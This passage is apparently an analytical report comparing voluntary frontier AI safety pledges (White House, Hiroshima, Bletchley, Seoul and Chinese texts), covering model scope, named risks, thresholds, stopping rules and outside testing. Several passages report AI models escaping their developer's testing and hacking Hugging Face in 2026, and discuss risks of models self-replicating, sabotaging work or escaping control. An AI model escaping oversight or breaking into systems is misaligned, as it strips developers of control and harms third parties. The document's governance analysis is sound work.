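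AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) goes further than Singer and states that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul ones. That seems too strong, because only four of the eight older headings clearly appear in the Chinese commitments, which also lack most of what was distinctive about Seoul.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, released a revised version in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first five commitments stayed the same, the sixth changed and a seventh was added. Five more companies joined, bringing the total to 22, although AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. In CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the sixth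 commitment now covers the misuse of AI in high-risk situations but no longer mentions bias or discrimination. The seventh commits companies to share their experience of identifying and controlling risks, which brings the Chinese text closer to the second item of the White House commitments from two years earlier.

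## Which models and which risks the texts cover

All four pledges are about the most advanced AI, but none gives a measurement for deciding which models count. In July 2023 the White House compared new models with the best on the market, and in September it compared them with each company's own best model. The other texts rely on general descriptions. Of the four, the Hiroshima code lists the most risks, while the Seoul commitments attach their main duties to "severe risks" without defining the term.

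### How each text defines its models

The July 2023 commitments cover "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named five models to mark that frontier: the language models GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, and the image generator DALL-E 2. On the day of the announcement, the clause therefore covered no model that the public could use. It did not cover Llama 2, for example, which Meta had released that week. A note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), describes the commitments as applying "only to the next generation".

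The limit applies only to the five of the eight promises that mention particular models. These cover red-teaming, model weights, bounties, marking AI-generated content and public reports. The other three cover sharing information, research on societal risks and AI for great challenges, and they apply to a company however weak its models are.

The word "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the day a model is released. On the first reading, the pledge covers every later model that surpasses GPT-4. On the second, it covers only models that surpass everything already released, so a company whose models never do so would never have to red-team one under the pledge. The first reading seems more natural, because the named examples would soon have become useless if the threshold rose with each new leading model, but the wording allows both.

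The word "overall" also matters because it excludes most specialised systems, as Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, pointed out three days after the announcement in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the same commentary, his colleague Caleb Withers described a drug-discovery tool that researchers had "inverted" to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool is far less powerful than GPT-4 overall, so a signatory could release a better version without testing it under the July pledge, even though chemical weapons are on the pledge's list of risks. Image generators are a partial exception, since the mention of DALL-E 2 implies that they have their own frontier. The clause names no audio model, although one of the promises is about marking AI-generated sound.

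The White House's second version, issued in September 2023, covers models that are more powerful overall than the signatory's own "current most advanced model". This change made a large difference to the eight companies that joined that month. Under the July clause, Cohere, for example, could have released its best model yet without red-teaming it, as long as GPT-4 was more powerful. Under the September clause, any release that beats Cohere's previous best is covered. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) describes the new commitments as "mirroring" the July ones, which is true of the eight promises but not of their scope. The September document doesn't mention the first seven companies, so any of them that fell behind the most powerful models could presumably still rely on the July clause.

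The G7 wrote its Hiroshima code for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). The code has no reference model, date or test for deciding which systems qualify. It asks organisations to act in proportion to the risks, so developers unsure whether the code covers them can still base their effort on the level of risk.

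The UK government's Bletchley statement describes planned testing of "the next generation" of models, and elsewhere refers to new or frontier models. The only hint of a date is that the UK's institute would be ready for models due in 2024. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* noted that it wasn't clear which models would be tested, or when. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists a slightly broader discussion from the previous day, a roundtable on the misuse of "recent and next generation" models.

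The Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The word "match" means that a company is covered even if its model only equals the most advanced ones. The definition applies to every mention of a model in the text, so even the promise to research societal risks concerns only frontier models.

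### Three invented models

An example shows how far apart these definitions are. Suppose that there is a single agreed scale of capability, which there isn't, and that GPT-4 scored 100 on it in July 2023. By late 2024 the best model on the market scores 130. Three new models come out on the same day:

- Crag scores 140 and becomes the new leader. Its maker also built the model that scores 130.
- Fen scores 90. It comes from a company whose previous best scored 70.
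- Tarn scores 125. It is a cheap model from the maker of Crag.

| Text | Crag (new leader) | Fen (laggard's best yet) | Tarn (cheap, just below the frontier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023, if the frontier stays at GPT-4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| White House, July 2023, if the frontier moves | Yes | No | No |
| White House, September 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hiroshima code | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
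| Bletchley testing statement | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| Seoul commitments | Yes | No | Arguable |

Only the September wording clearly covers Fen, because it is the only one that doesn't depend on what other companies have built. It is less obvious whether it should cover Fen. Anyone who wants a more capable model can already get one, so Fen probably adds little danger. But its maker has never handled a model this strong and may have less practice at testing than the leading companies do.

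Tarn is the more worrying omission, because it is well ahead of GPT-4 and cheap enough that it may end up with more users than Crag. The September clause misses it only because its maker has a better model. If a rival whose previous best scored 110 had built Tarn, the clause would cover it. Whether the Seoul definition covers Tarn depends on how many models count as "the most advanced", since Tarn falls short of the top one or two but probably matches some of the top ten. The company that built Tarn decides how many count, because the text names nobody else to do so.

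In 2023 the September White House clause was clearly broader than the July one for companies behind the leaders. By late 2026, however, almost any new general-purpose model from a serious developer outperforms GPT-4. If the frontier in the July clause is fixed, that clause now covers nearly all of these models, including cheap ones like Tarn that the September clause leaves out.

### Capability and computing power

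Later laws mostly set their thresholds by the computing power used in training rather than by comparing models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the National Law Review, its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* compares this with the EU's AI Act, where the corresponding threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as high. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, without knowing anything about its rivals or having to interpret the phrase "overall more powerful".

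But developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest could still be above 10²⁶.

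Crag could therefore be the best model in the world and still fall below California's threshold. The July, September and Seoul wordings, the three with signatories, would all cover it. SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold, so Anthropic may well remain a frontier developer under the law. But a duty tied to a particular frontier model would not apply to most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

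California's lawmakers anticipated part of this, as the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) accept that models behind the frontier may also come to pose catastrophic risks. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into effect, still treats which companies to cover as a design choice. Even Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a friendly account of the law, says that the definition "leaves room for improvement".

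Kaplan's article is mainly about another possible yardstick, pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model compresses text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike the wording of the 2023 pledges, loss is a number, and it is closer to capability than a count of operations is. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

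The capability tests in the pledges have held up better than the 10²⁶ compute threshold in one respect, because a new leading model stays in scope even if a more efficient method was used to train it. But outsiders can't easily tell when a company has misapplied the tests. For example, the White House text gives them no way to disprove a developer's claim that its new model isn't more powerful "overall" than its last one.

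### The risks that each text names

The July text requires companies to give "significant attention" to five areas in their red-teaming: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; tool use, including control of physical systems; self-replication, in which a model copies itself; and societal risks such as bias.

The document covers radiological risks but not nuclear weapons, and it gives no reason for the omission. Radiological risks come from spreading radioactive material, which is a different problem from building a nuclear bomb. A company could still test for nuclear risks under the broader phrase "national security concerns", but the document doesn't commit it to doing so.

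| Risk | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Named | Named | Only as "national security" | Only as "severe risks" |
| Nuclear weapons | Not named | Named | Only as "national security" | Only as "severe risks" |
| Hacking | Named | Named | Only as "national security" | Only as "severe risks" |
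| Tool use and control of physical systems | Named | Named, with critical infrastructure | Not named | Not named |
| Models that copy themselves | Named | Named, with models that train other models | Not named | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Named | Only as "societal" risks | Only as "societal risks", for research |
| Disinformation, democracy and human rights | Not named | Named | Only as "societal" risks | Only as "societal risks", for research |
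| Chain reactions across a city or sector | Not named | Named | Not named | Not named |

Next to self-replication, the G7 code adds the risk of models "training other models", which neither the White House text nor the Seoul text mentions by name. Three years later, California was considering a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The proposal appears in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), alongside baseline standards for all AI companies.

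None of the four texts names the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, although self-replication comes close. Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that OpenAI's own models escaped testing that year and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The White House and G7 lists each cover parts of what happened, since a company that followed either one would have tested for hacking and tool use. But testing these skills separately may not show whether a model will combine them to get out of a test.

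The Hiroshima code has the longest list of risks, but its duty to address them is weak. White House signatories "will ensure" that their red-teaming gives significant attention to the five areas. Organisations that endorse the Hiroshima code "commit to devote attention" to its seven areas "as appropriate", so a developer can set aside threats to democracy or the risk of chain reactions if it considers them irrelevant to its product. Elsewhere the code says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to human rights. This is very broad, and the code doesn't explain how to judge whether a system has had any of these effects.

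The Seoul text, by contrast, requires safety frameworks to focus on "severe risks". It doesn't define "severe" or give examples, although each company must provide its own examples when it sets thresholds. The general duty to assess risks, in the first numbered paragraph, isn't limited to severe ones. The text mentions societal risk only as a subject for research, in the sentence that repeats the White House headings. A company could decide that large-scale discrimination is a severe risk and set a threshold for it, but the text doesn't require it to.

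SB 53 is an example of a definition the commitments could have included. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of event that count, such as help with making weapons or a model that evades its developer's control, and excludes others, including harm from information that was already public. People can disagree about the threshold of 50, but because the law sets it, a company can't quietly choose its own.

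### The dispute over breadth

Critics had already objected to the focus on extreme dangers before the Seoul text existed. Axios reports that civil society groups at the Bletchley summit called on governments to prioritize regulating "well established harms that impact people's rights and daily lives now". Trade unions made a similar argument in an open letter. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, welcomed testing before release but warned about further entrenching the power of a handful of private companies over the economy and social institutions. Managers of medium-sized technology companies also complained that the UK had invited only companies with the largest models.

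The first criticism fits the Seoul text well. In July 2023, bias was one of five areas that companies promised to test for, and a subject they should discuss in their public reports. The Seoul text, ten months later, does not use the word "bias", and its testing promises no longer cover societal risk.

The scope clauses make the problem worse, even in the White House text. People who lose a job offer or a loan because of a biased system are usually dealing with an ordinary product, often built on an older or specialised model. The July commitments name bias as a risk but require companies to test for it only in models more powerful than the frontier at the time, so a hiring tool built on GPT-4 was outside the testing promise from the start. Adding more societal risks to the list would have done little for the people affected unless the White House had also widened the definition of covered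 models.

Fist gives the main defence of a narrow scope in his commentary. He thought it important to regulate specialised systems too, but that getting voluntary promises from everyone who could build one would be "near impossible". The seven companies at the White House, by contrast, included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to develop frontier models. Ee and O'Brien write in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the explicit focus on frontier models was one of the things that made the announcement notable.

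A similar argument supports a short list of risks. Michael Depp, another CNAS researcher, noted that red-teaming even the July list would take very wide expertise, since the dangers on it come from fields that existed long before AI did. Each extra risk means finding more specialists and agreeing on more tests. A short list also makes it easier for a company to accept a demanding promise, such as the one at Seoul to stop when severe risks stay above the thresholds. Sixteen companies would be unlikely to promise the same about bias, because every large language model has some and people disagree about how much is too much. Other measures could deal with present harms one at a time, as the pledges on election deepfakes and sexual images did in 2024.

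The wording of the pledges gives this defence some support. The Hiroshima code names the most risks and uses some of the weakest verbs, while the Seoul text names the fewest risks and makes the firmest single promise. Three texts are too few to prove a pattern, though, and the G7 had another reason for soft wording, because it was writing for organisations that hadn't agreed to anything.

The White House text listed bias alongside chemical weapons and included a firm duty to test for both. So promises to test and report don't need a narrow list of risks. A promise to stop may need one, because companies must be able to recognise when they have reached the point at which it applies. The governments and companies at Seoul could have kept bias in the testing and reporting promises while limiting the promise to stop to severe risks.

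The defence would also be stronger if the Seoul text had defined its narrower subject, severe risks. Companies can promise more about a short list of dangers partly because everyone knows what is on it, but each Seoul signatory made a demanding promise about severe risks and then decided for itself which risks were severe.

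## Risk thresholds and the promise to stop

Of the four main pledges, only the Seoul commitments of May 2024 require companies to set risk thresholds. The White House text requires companies to test whether their models can hack or help with biological weapons, but it doesn't specify what should follow from a bad result, so a company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still keep its promise to test. The Bletchley testing statement sets no thresholds either. The Hiroshima code calls systems that pose substantial risks "not acceptable", but doesn't define the level at which a risk becomes substantial.

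The UK government's list of October 2023 introduced thresholds under the heading of responsible capability scaling. The government suggested that companies define thresholds concretely enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had reached one. It also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, because a model might improve so much between tests that it overshoots the real one. But it conceded that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk, and proposed also weighing other evidence, such as expert forecasts. That makes the first suggestion harder to meet, because observers are less likely to agree when they have to use judgment.

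### Seoul paragraphs II to IV, step by step

Under paragraph II of the Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it makes the decision itself and needs nobody's approval. It should also explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and align with any relevant international agreements that its government has joined. No shared thresholds existed yet, but at the end of the same summit 27 countries agreed to start developing some, as the UK government announced.

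A note at the end of the text lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, as long as it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. This choice affects how the rest of the promise works, because a model that passes a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a known pathogen, normally stays past it. Filters and access controls don't change what the underlying model can do. But better safeguards can bring a model back under a threshold defined by risk, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack.

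The next two paragraphs of the Seoul text refer to keeping risks below thresholds, which fits thresholds defined by risk better than thresholds defined by capability. Most published frameworks define theirs by capability. A company with a capability threshold has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough without a number to compare them with, and the Seoul text sets no standard for "adequately mitigated".

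Companies must also monitor how close a model is to a threshold, though the text doesn't specify how often. Under Paragraph III, they are to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights.

Paragraph IV requires each company to have a process for when a model reaches a threshold. Under that process, the company continues only if it assesses that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", companies commit not to develop or deploy the model at all if mitigations "cannot be applied" to keep the risk below the threshold.

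"In the extreme" most naturally describes the last step of the process, after everything else has failed, but a company could also read it as limiting the promise to extreme cases. The word "cannot" leaves companies more room, because one that could make its model safe with six more months of work hasn't reached the point where mitigations cannot be applied. The requirement about residual risk should still hold the company back during those six months, but the company itself assesses that risk. Paragraph IV makes no exception based on what other developers do.

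### A biological threshold, from setting to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a company might carry out these paragraphs. OpenAI gives its closest attention to risks that meet five criteria. One is severity, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another is that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way with the tools available in 2021.

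OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps people with only a basic technical background create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

Take an imaginary OpenAI model called Sedge:

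1. Staff run automated tests on a version of Sedge that almost never refuses. The tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. OpenAI has decided beforehand that a score of 70% would suggest High, and Sedge scores 76%. (Both figures are invented.)
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders. The score doesn't bind the group. It can decide that Sedge has reached High, or first order slower studies, such as laboratory trials.
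3. The group decides on High. Staff then report on how someone could misuse Sedge, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

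If Sedge had reached Critical, OpenAI's rule would have required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. The group may consult outside experts at several points, but OpenAI does not need agreement from anyone outside the company.

Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold may be the hardest step. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. In cases like this, it has added the safeguards as a precaution and found the cost reasonable. Halting as a precaution would cost a company far more if it were equally unsure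 about a threshold that required it to stop.

### What the published frameworks contain

METR first compared the frameworks in August 2024, when it studied three. All three had thresholds and conditions for halting. The December 2025 version covers twelve companies, all Seoul signatories, and their stopping rules are less consistent.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
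|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six frameworks have all three elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Paragraph IV covers both development and deployment, so by METR's count half of the companies had published a framework that left out part of what they had promised. The count also includes some weakly worded elements, because METR checked whether each element was present, not how firm it was. For example, METR counts xAI's framework as having thresholds, although xAI says only that it "may utilize" them.

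In the excerpts that METR reproduces, the companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Those baselines stay fixed whatever competitors release. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so if a rival's model already gives the same help, Meta's could presumably give it too without crossing the threshold.

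### OpenAI's rule about rivals, and its pause in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework deals with rivals more openly. It allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism as soon as the framework came out.

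The provision is hard to call a breach of Seoul paragraph IV. The capability thresholds stay the same, and only the safeguards that count as sufficient can change, which the Seoul text lets each company decide. OpenAI also published the conditions in advance. But the provision allows OpenAI to also consider how much risk its model adds to the risk already posed by the rival's. Safeguards that OpenAI would previously have considered too weak could be sufficient by that measure.

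The rule for Critical models was tested in August 2026. OpenAI was dealing with its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under the strictest security rules, while a significant number of other tasks were paused.

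On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later (Franzen 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*), 27 days after first determining that it might be at that level.

This is the best evidence so far that a published threshold can make a leading company slow down. OpenAI accepted delays, and by its estimate the new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But the break-in was also a reason for the pause.

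OpenAI was also still working out its safeguards when it needed them. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it described an update as still to come. Paragraph III arguably allows this, since it covers how companies will identify safeguards and doesn't require a finished list. The drawback is that a company may end up setting its standard for a dangerous model while waiting to release that model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

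### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic went further than OpenAI. In its first policy, of September 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

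Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is to make strong arguments that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix sets out the cases in which it still promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

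- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither promise applies if even one competitor with a comparable model has weak safeguards. Crossing a biological threshold doesn't by itself trigger a delay. For a model that could help novices make known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections, and it expects but doesn't guarantee that it will meet its own recommendations.

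The new policy does add checks. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the report. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it is free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this was already true and doesn't oblige it to pause.

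Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Semafor reported that an executive made the same point to TIME. Anthropic also says in its announcement that unclear test results make it hard to persuade others of the danger, that governments have moved slowly, and that one company may be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. It could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

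### Whether the Seoul text allows it

Version 3.0 doesn't fit paragraph IV as written. Under that paragraph, companies must stop if they can't keep risks below their thresholds, whatever their rivals do. Anthropic now allows for continuing even when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, because they add little to the total risk. A company might try to reconcile the two by defining its thresholds in terms of added risk, which the Seoul note on thresholds probably permits. But Anthropic presents the change as giving up a unilateral commitment, not as a new way of measuring risk.

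Anthropic's better defence is the sentence that lets companies' approaches "evolve". Anthropic met its condition by publishing the change and the reasons for it, but it is less clear that the sentence covers a change this large. It refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which suggests that even the promise to stop may change. However, those approaches are meant to achieve three outcomes, including effective risk management, and the stated ground for changing them is "the evolving state of the science". Anthropic's difficulty with biology tests is a scientific reason, but competition and slow governments are not. The narrower reading, that companies may change their methods but not abandon the promise, seems to me the better interpretation of the text, because otherwise a company could drop any of the eight paragraphs as long as it explained why.

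### The critics' case

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. He reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had scaled back its safety commitments because of competitive pressure. Mowshowitz thinks this account oversimplifies the change and leaves a lot out, but he doesn't find it wrong.

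The critics are right that a promise to stop matters most when stopping means falling behind competitors. Competition was not new to Anthropic, which had rivals when it wrote its first policy and when it signed the Seoul text. It says it had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time its models became this capable. It also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

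Anthropic's argument for the change is stronger for some kinds of risk than for others. If a rival already sells an unprotected model that helps novices make biological weapons, an attacker can use that one, and Anthropic would prevent little harm by withholding its own. The argument is much weaker for a model that might sabotage its developer's work or escape the developer's control. A rival's dangerous model doesn't make Anthropic's any safer, and each additional dangerous model adds another chance of sabotage or escape.

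## Testing by outsiders and access for governments

Under the Seoul commitments, a company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has reached them. Testing by outsiders is the obvious check on that judgment, and all four main pledges mention it, but none gives a named tester the right to examine a model before release. Even the Bletchley statement, which discusses government testing at the greatest length, contains no promise by a company to hand over a model.

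Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the Bletchley summit as the UK prime minister's representative, gave MPs two reasons for involving governments (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He argued that companies don't know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats to test for them properly. He also expected competition to shorten testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival in chatbots, but he thought it would face very strong commercial pressure to release its next model early.

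### Who tests, and when

| Text | Who tests | When | Part played by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | The company, drawing on "independent domain experts" | For each major public release in scope | General engagement; no access to models |
| Hiroshima code | The company and independent outsiders | At "several checkpoints", above all before release | Receive information "as appropriate" |
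| Bletchley testing statement | Developers, plus external evaluators | Before and after release | See that external evaluations happen |
| Seoul commitments | The company, plus outside evaluators "as appropriate" | Before release, and "as appropriate" before and during training | Home governments may test, and receive details the public doesn't get, "as appropriate" |

The White House text has the firmest wording on outside experts. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reports that this was the first time all seven companies had committed to letting outsiders test their systems before release. But the companies choose the experts and decide what to show them. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* notes that the commitments don't specify who will audit the technology. Even an afternoon's trial of a chatbot by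 two outside biologists could arguably count as drawing on independent experts.

The timing of the tests is partly implied. The numbered promise on red-teaming applies to "major public releases", with no explicit requirement that the tests come first. The July preface, which the September version lacks, describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public. In both versions, the promise on public reports also mentions adversarial testing "to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Such a test would make little sense after the launch, so the tests are evidently meant to come before release.

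The G7 code is more specific about timing. It advises developers, but does not require them, to test models in secure environments at several points in a model's life and to keep the documentation up to date. The code provides for sharing information about models with public authorities but does not mention letting them run tests themselves.

The Seoul commitments name governments as possible testers. Under paragraph I, in AGORA's copy, risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or home governments. A company should take account of any outside results it has, but this sentence doesn't oblige it to allow outside evaluations. The earlier sentence on best practices includes external red-teaming but doesn't name a tester.

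In the Seoul text, "home government" means the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. None of the 20 signatories is headquartered in the UK. (Google DeepMind is, but the signatory is Google.) So although the UK co-hosted the summit, the main text gives the UK's AI safety institute no role as a home government's tester. The institute could claim a role only as an independent evaluator, or as one of the "other bodies" that a company's home government considers appropriate.

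The text is even vaguer about the period before a model is finished. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) connects the promise to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, with the promise to share with trusted actors the details that companies can't make public. Neither promise specifies what a company should share at that stage. Before training there is no model to test, so a government could receive only plans and forecasts.

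### How much access a tester needs

"Access" can mean anything from a chatbot login to a copy of the model weights. Clifford told MPs that, as a rule of thumb, governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it. If people will use it through a chatbot, testers need the chatbot. If customers can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, testers need to be able to fine-tune it too. If the company plans to release the weights, testers need the full model.

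Clifford said the UK had not asked the companies it was negotiating with for model weights, because the public wasn't going to get them either. It had asked for "logging-free access", meaning that a company does not use the testers' inputs in future versions of its model. This matters because a list of questions written by weapons experts is itself sensitive.

The rule is sensible for misuse by customers but works less well for dangers that don't depend on a public launch. A thief who steals the weights gets the model without the filters around it, so a test of the filtered chatbot may understate what the thief could do. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from testing, so a government check just before release would have come too late. None of the four pledges deals with these differences.

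### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

In the testing statement, the UK government gave most of the duties to governments. Governments are responsible for the overall framework, and they plan to invest in testing and share results with other countries where companies will deploy a model. The only testing that developers acknowledged responsibility for is their own, and the word "access" does not appear in the statement.

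Even the governments' role in testing is limited. They recognise an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which a government could fulfil by making sure that a private evaluator tested the model. The role concerns models "developed within their countries", so for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta it would fall to the US government. The statement adds that countries where companies deploy the models keep their own responsibility to protect their citizens, but it doesn't give them a right to test.

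British officials described the outcome in much stronger terms. Three British documents came out on the same date: the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a general account of the two days; its press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023); and the prime minister's closing remarks, in Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. Clifford spoke to MPs six days later.

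| British account | What it has the companies agreeing to |
|---|---|
| Testing statement | Recognising the importance of collaborating with governments on tests |
| Chair's summary, opening | "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released" |
| Chair's summary, later passage | Supporting "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models |
| Press release | A "plan" for testing before and after release, with a role for governments |
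| Sunak's speech | Working with governments on tests before release, and deepening the UK's "privileged access" to models |
| Clifford's evidence | Working with governments to test their next models before release, without being bound to |

The two passages from the chair's summary are hard to reconcile. Testing can be independent without being state-led, and a company could "support" it by hiring a consultancy. The summary also refers to "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the UK institute on testing before release, but doesn't quote them or name the companies.

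Clifford told MPs that anyone who read the testing statement would see that the companies "agree to provide access" for tests of extreme national security risks, but the statement contains no such sentence. He may have been describing what the companies had told him in private. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) had reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. Clifford confirmed that it wasn't legally binding and said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

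The companies' own statements were more cautious. The press release quotes two executives, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both welcomed the new institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned giving it a model before release.

### The dispute of April 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK institute access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, took this in its newsletter as a strong sign that companies won't keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. The newsletter's main example was Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, which Anthropic had released without giving the institute time to test it.

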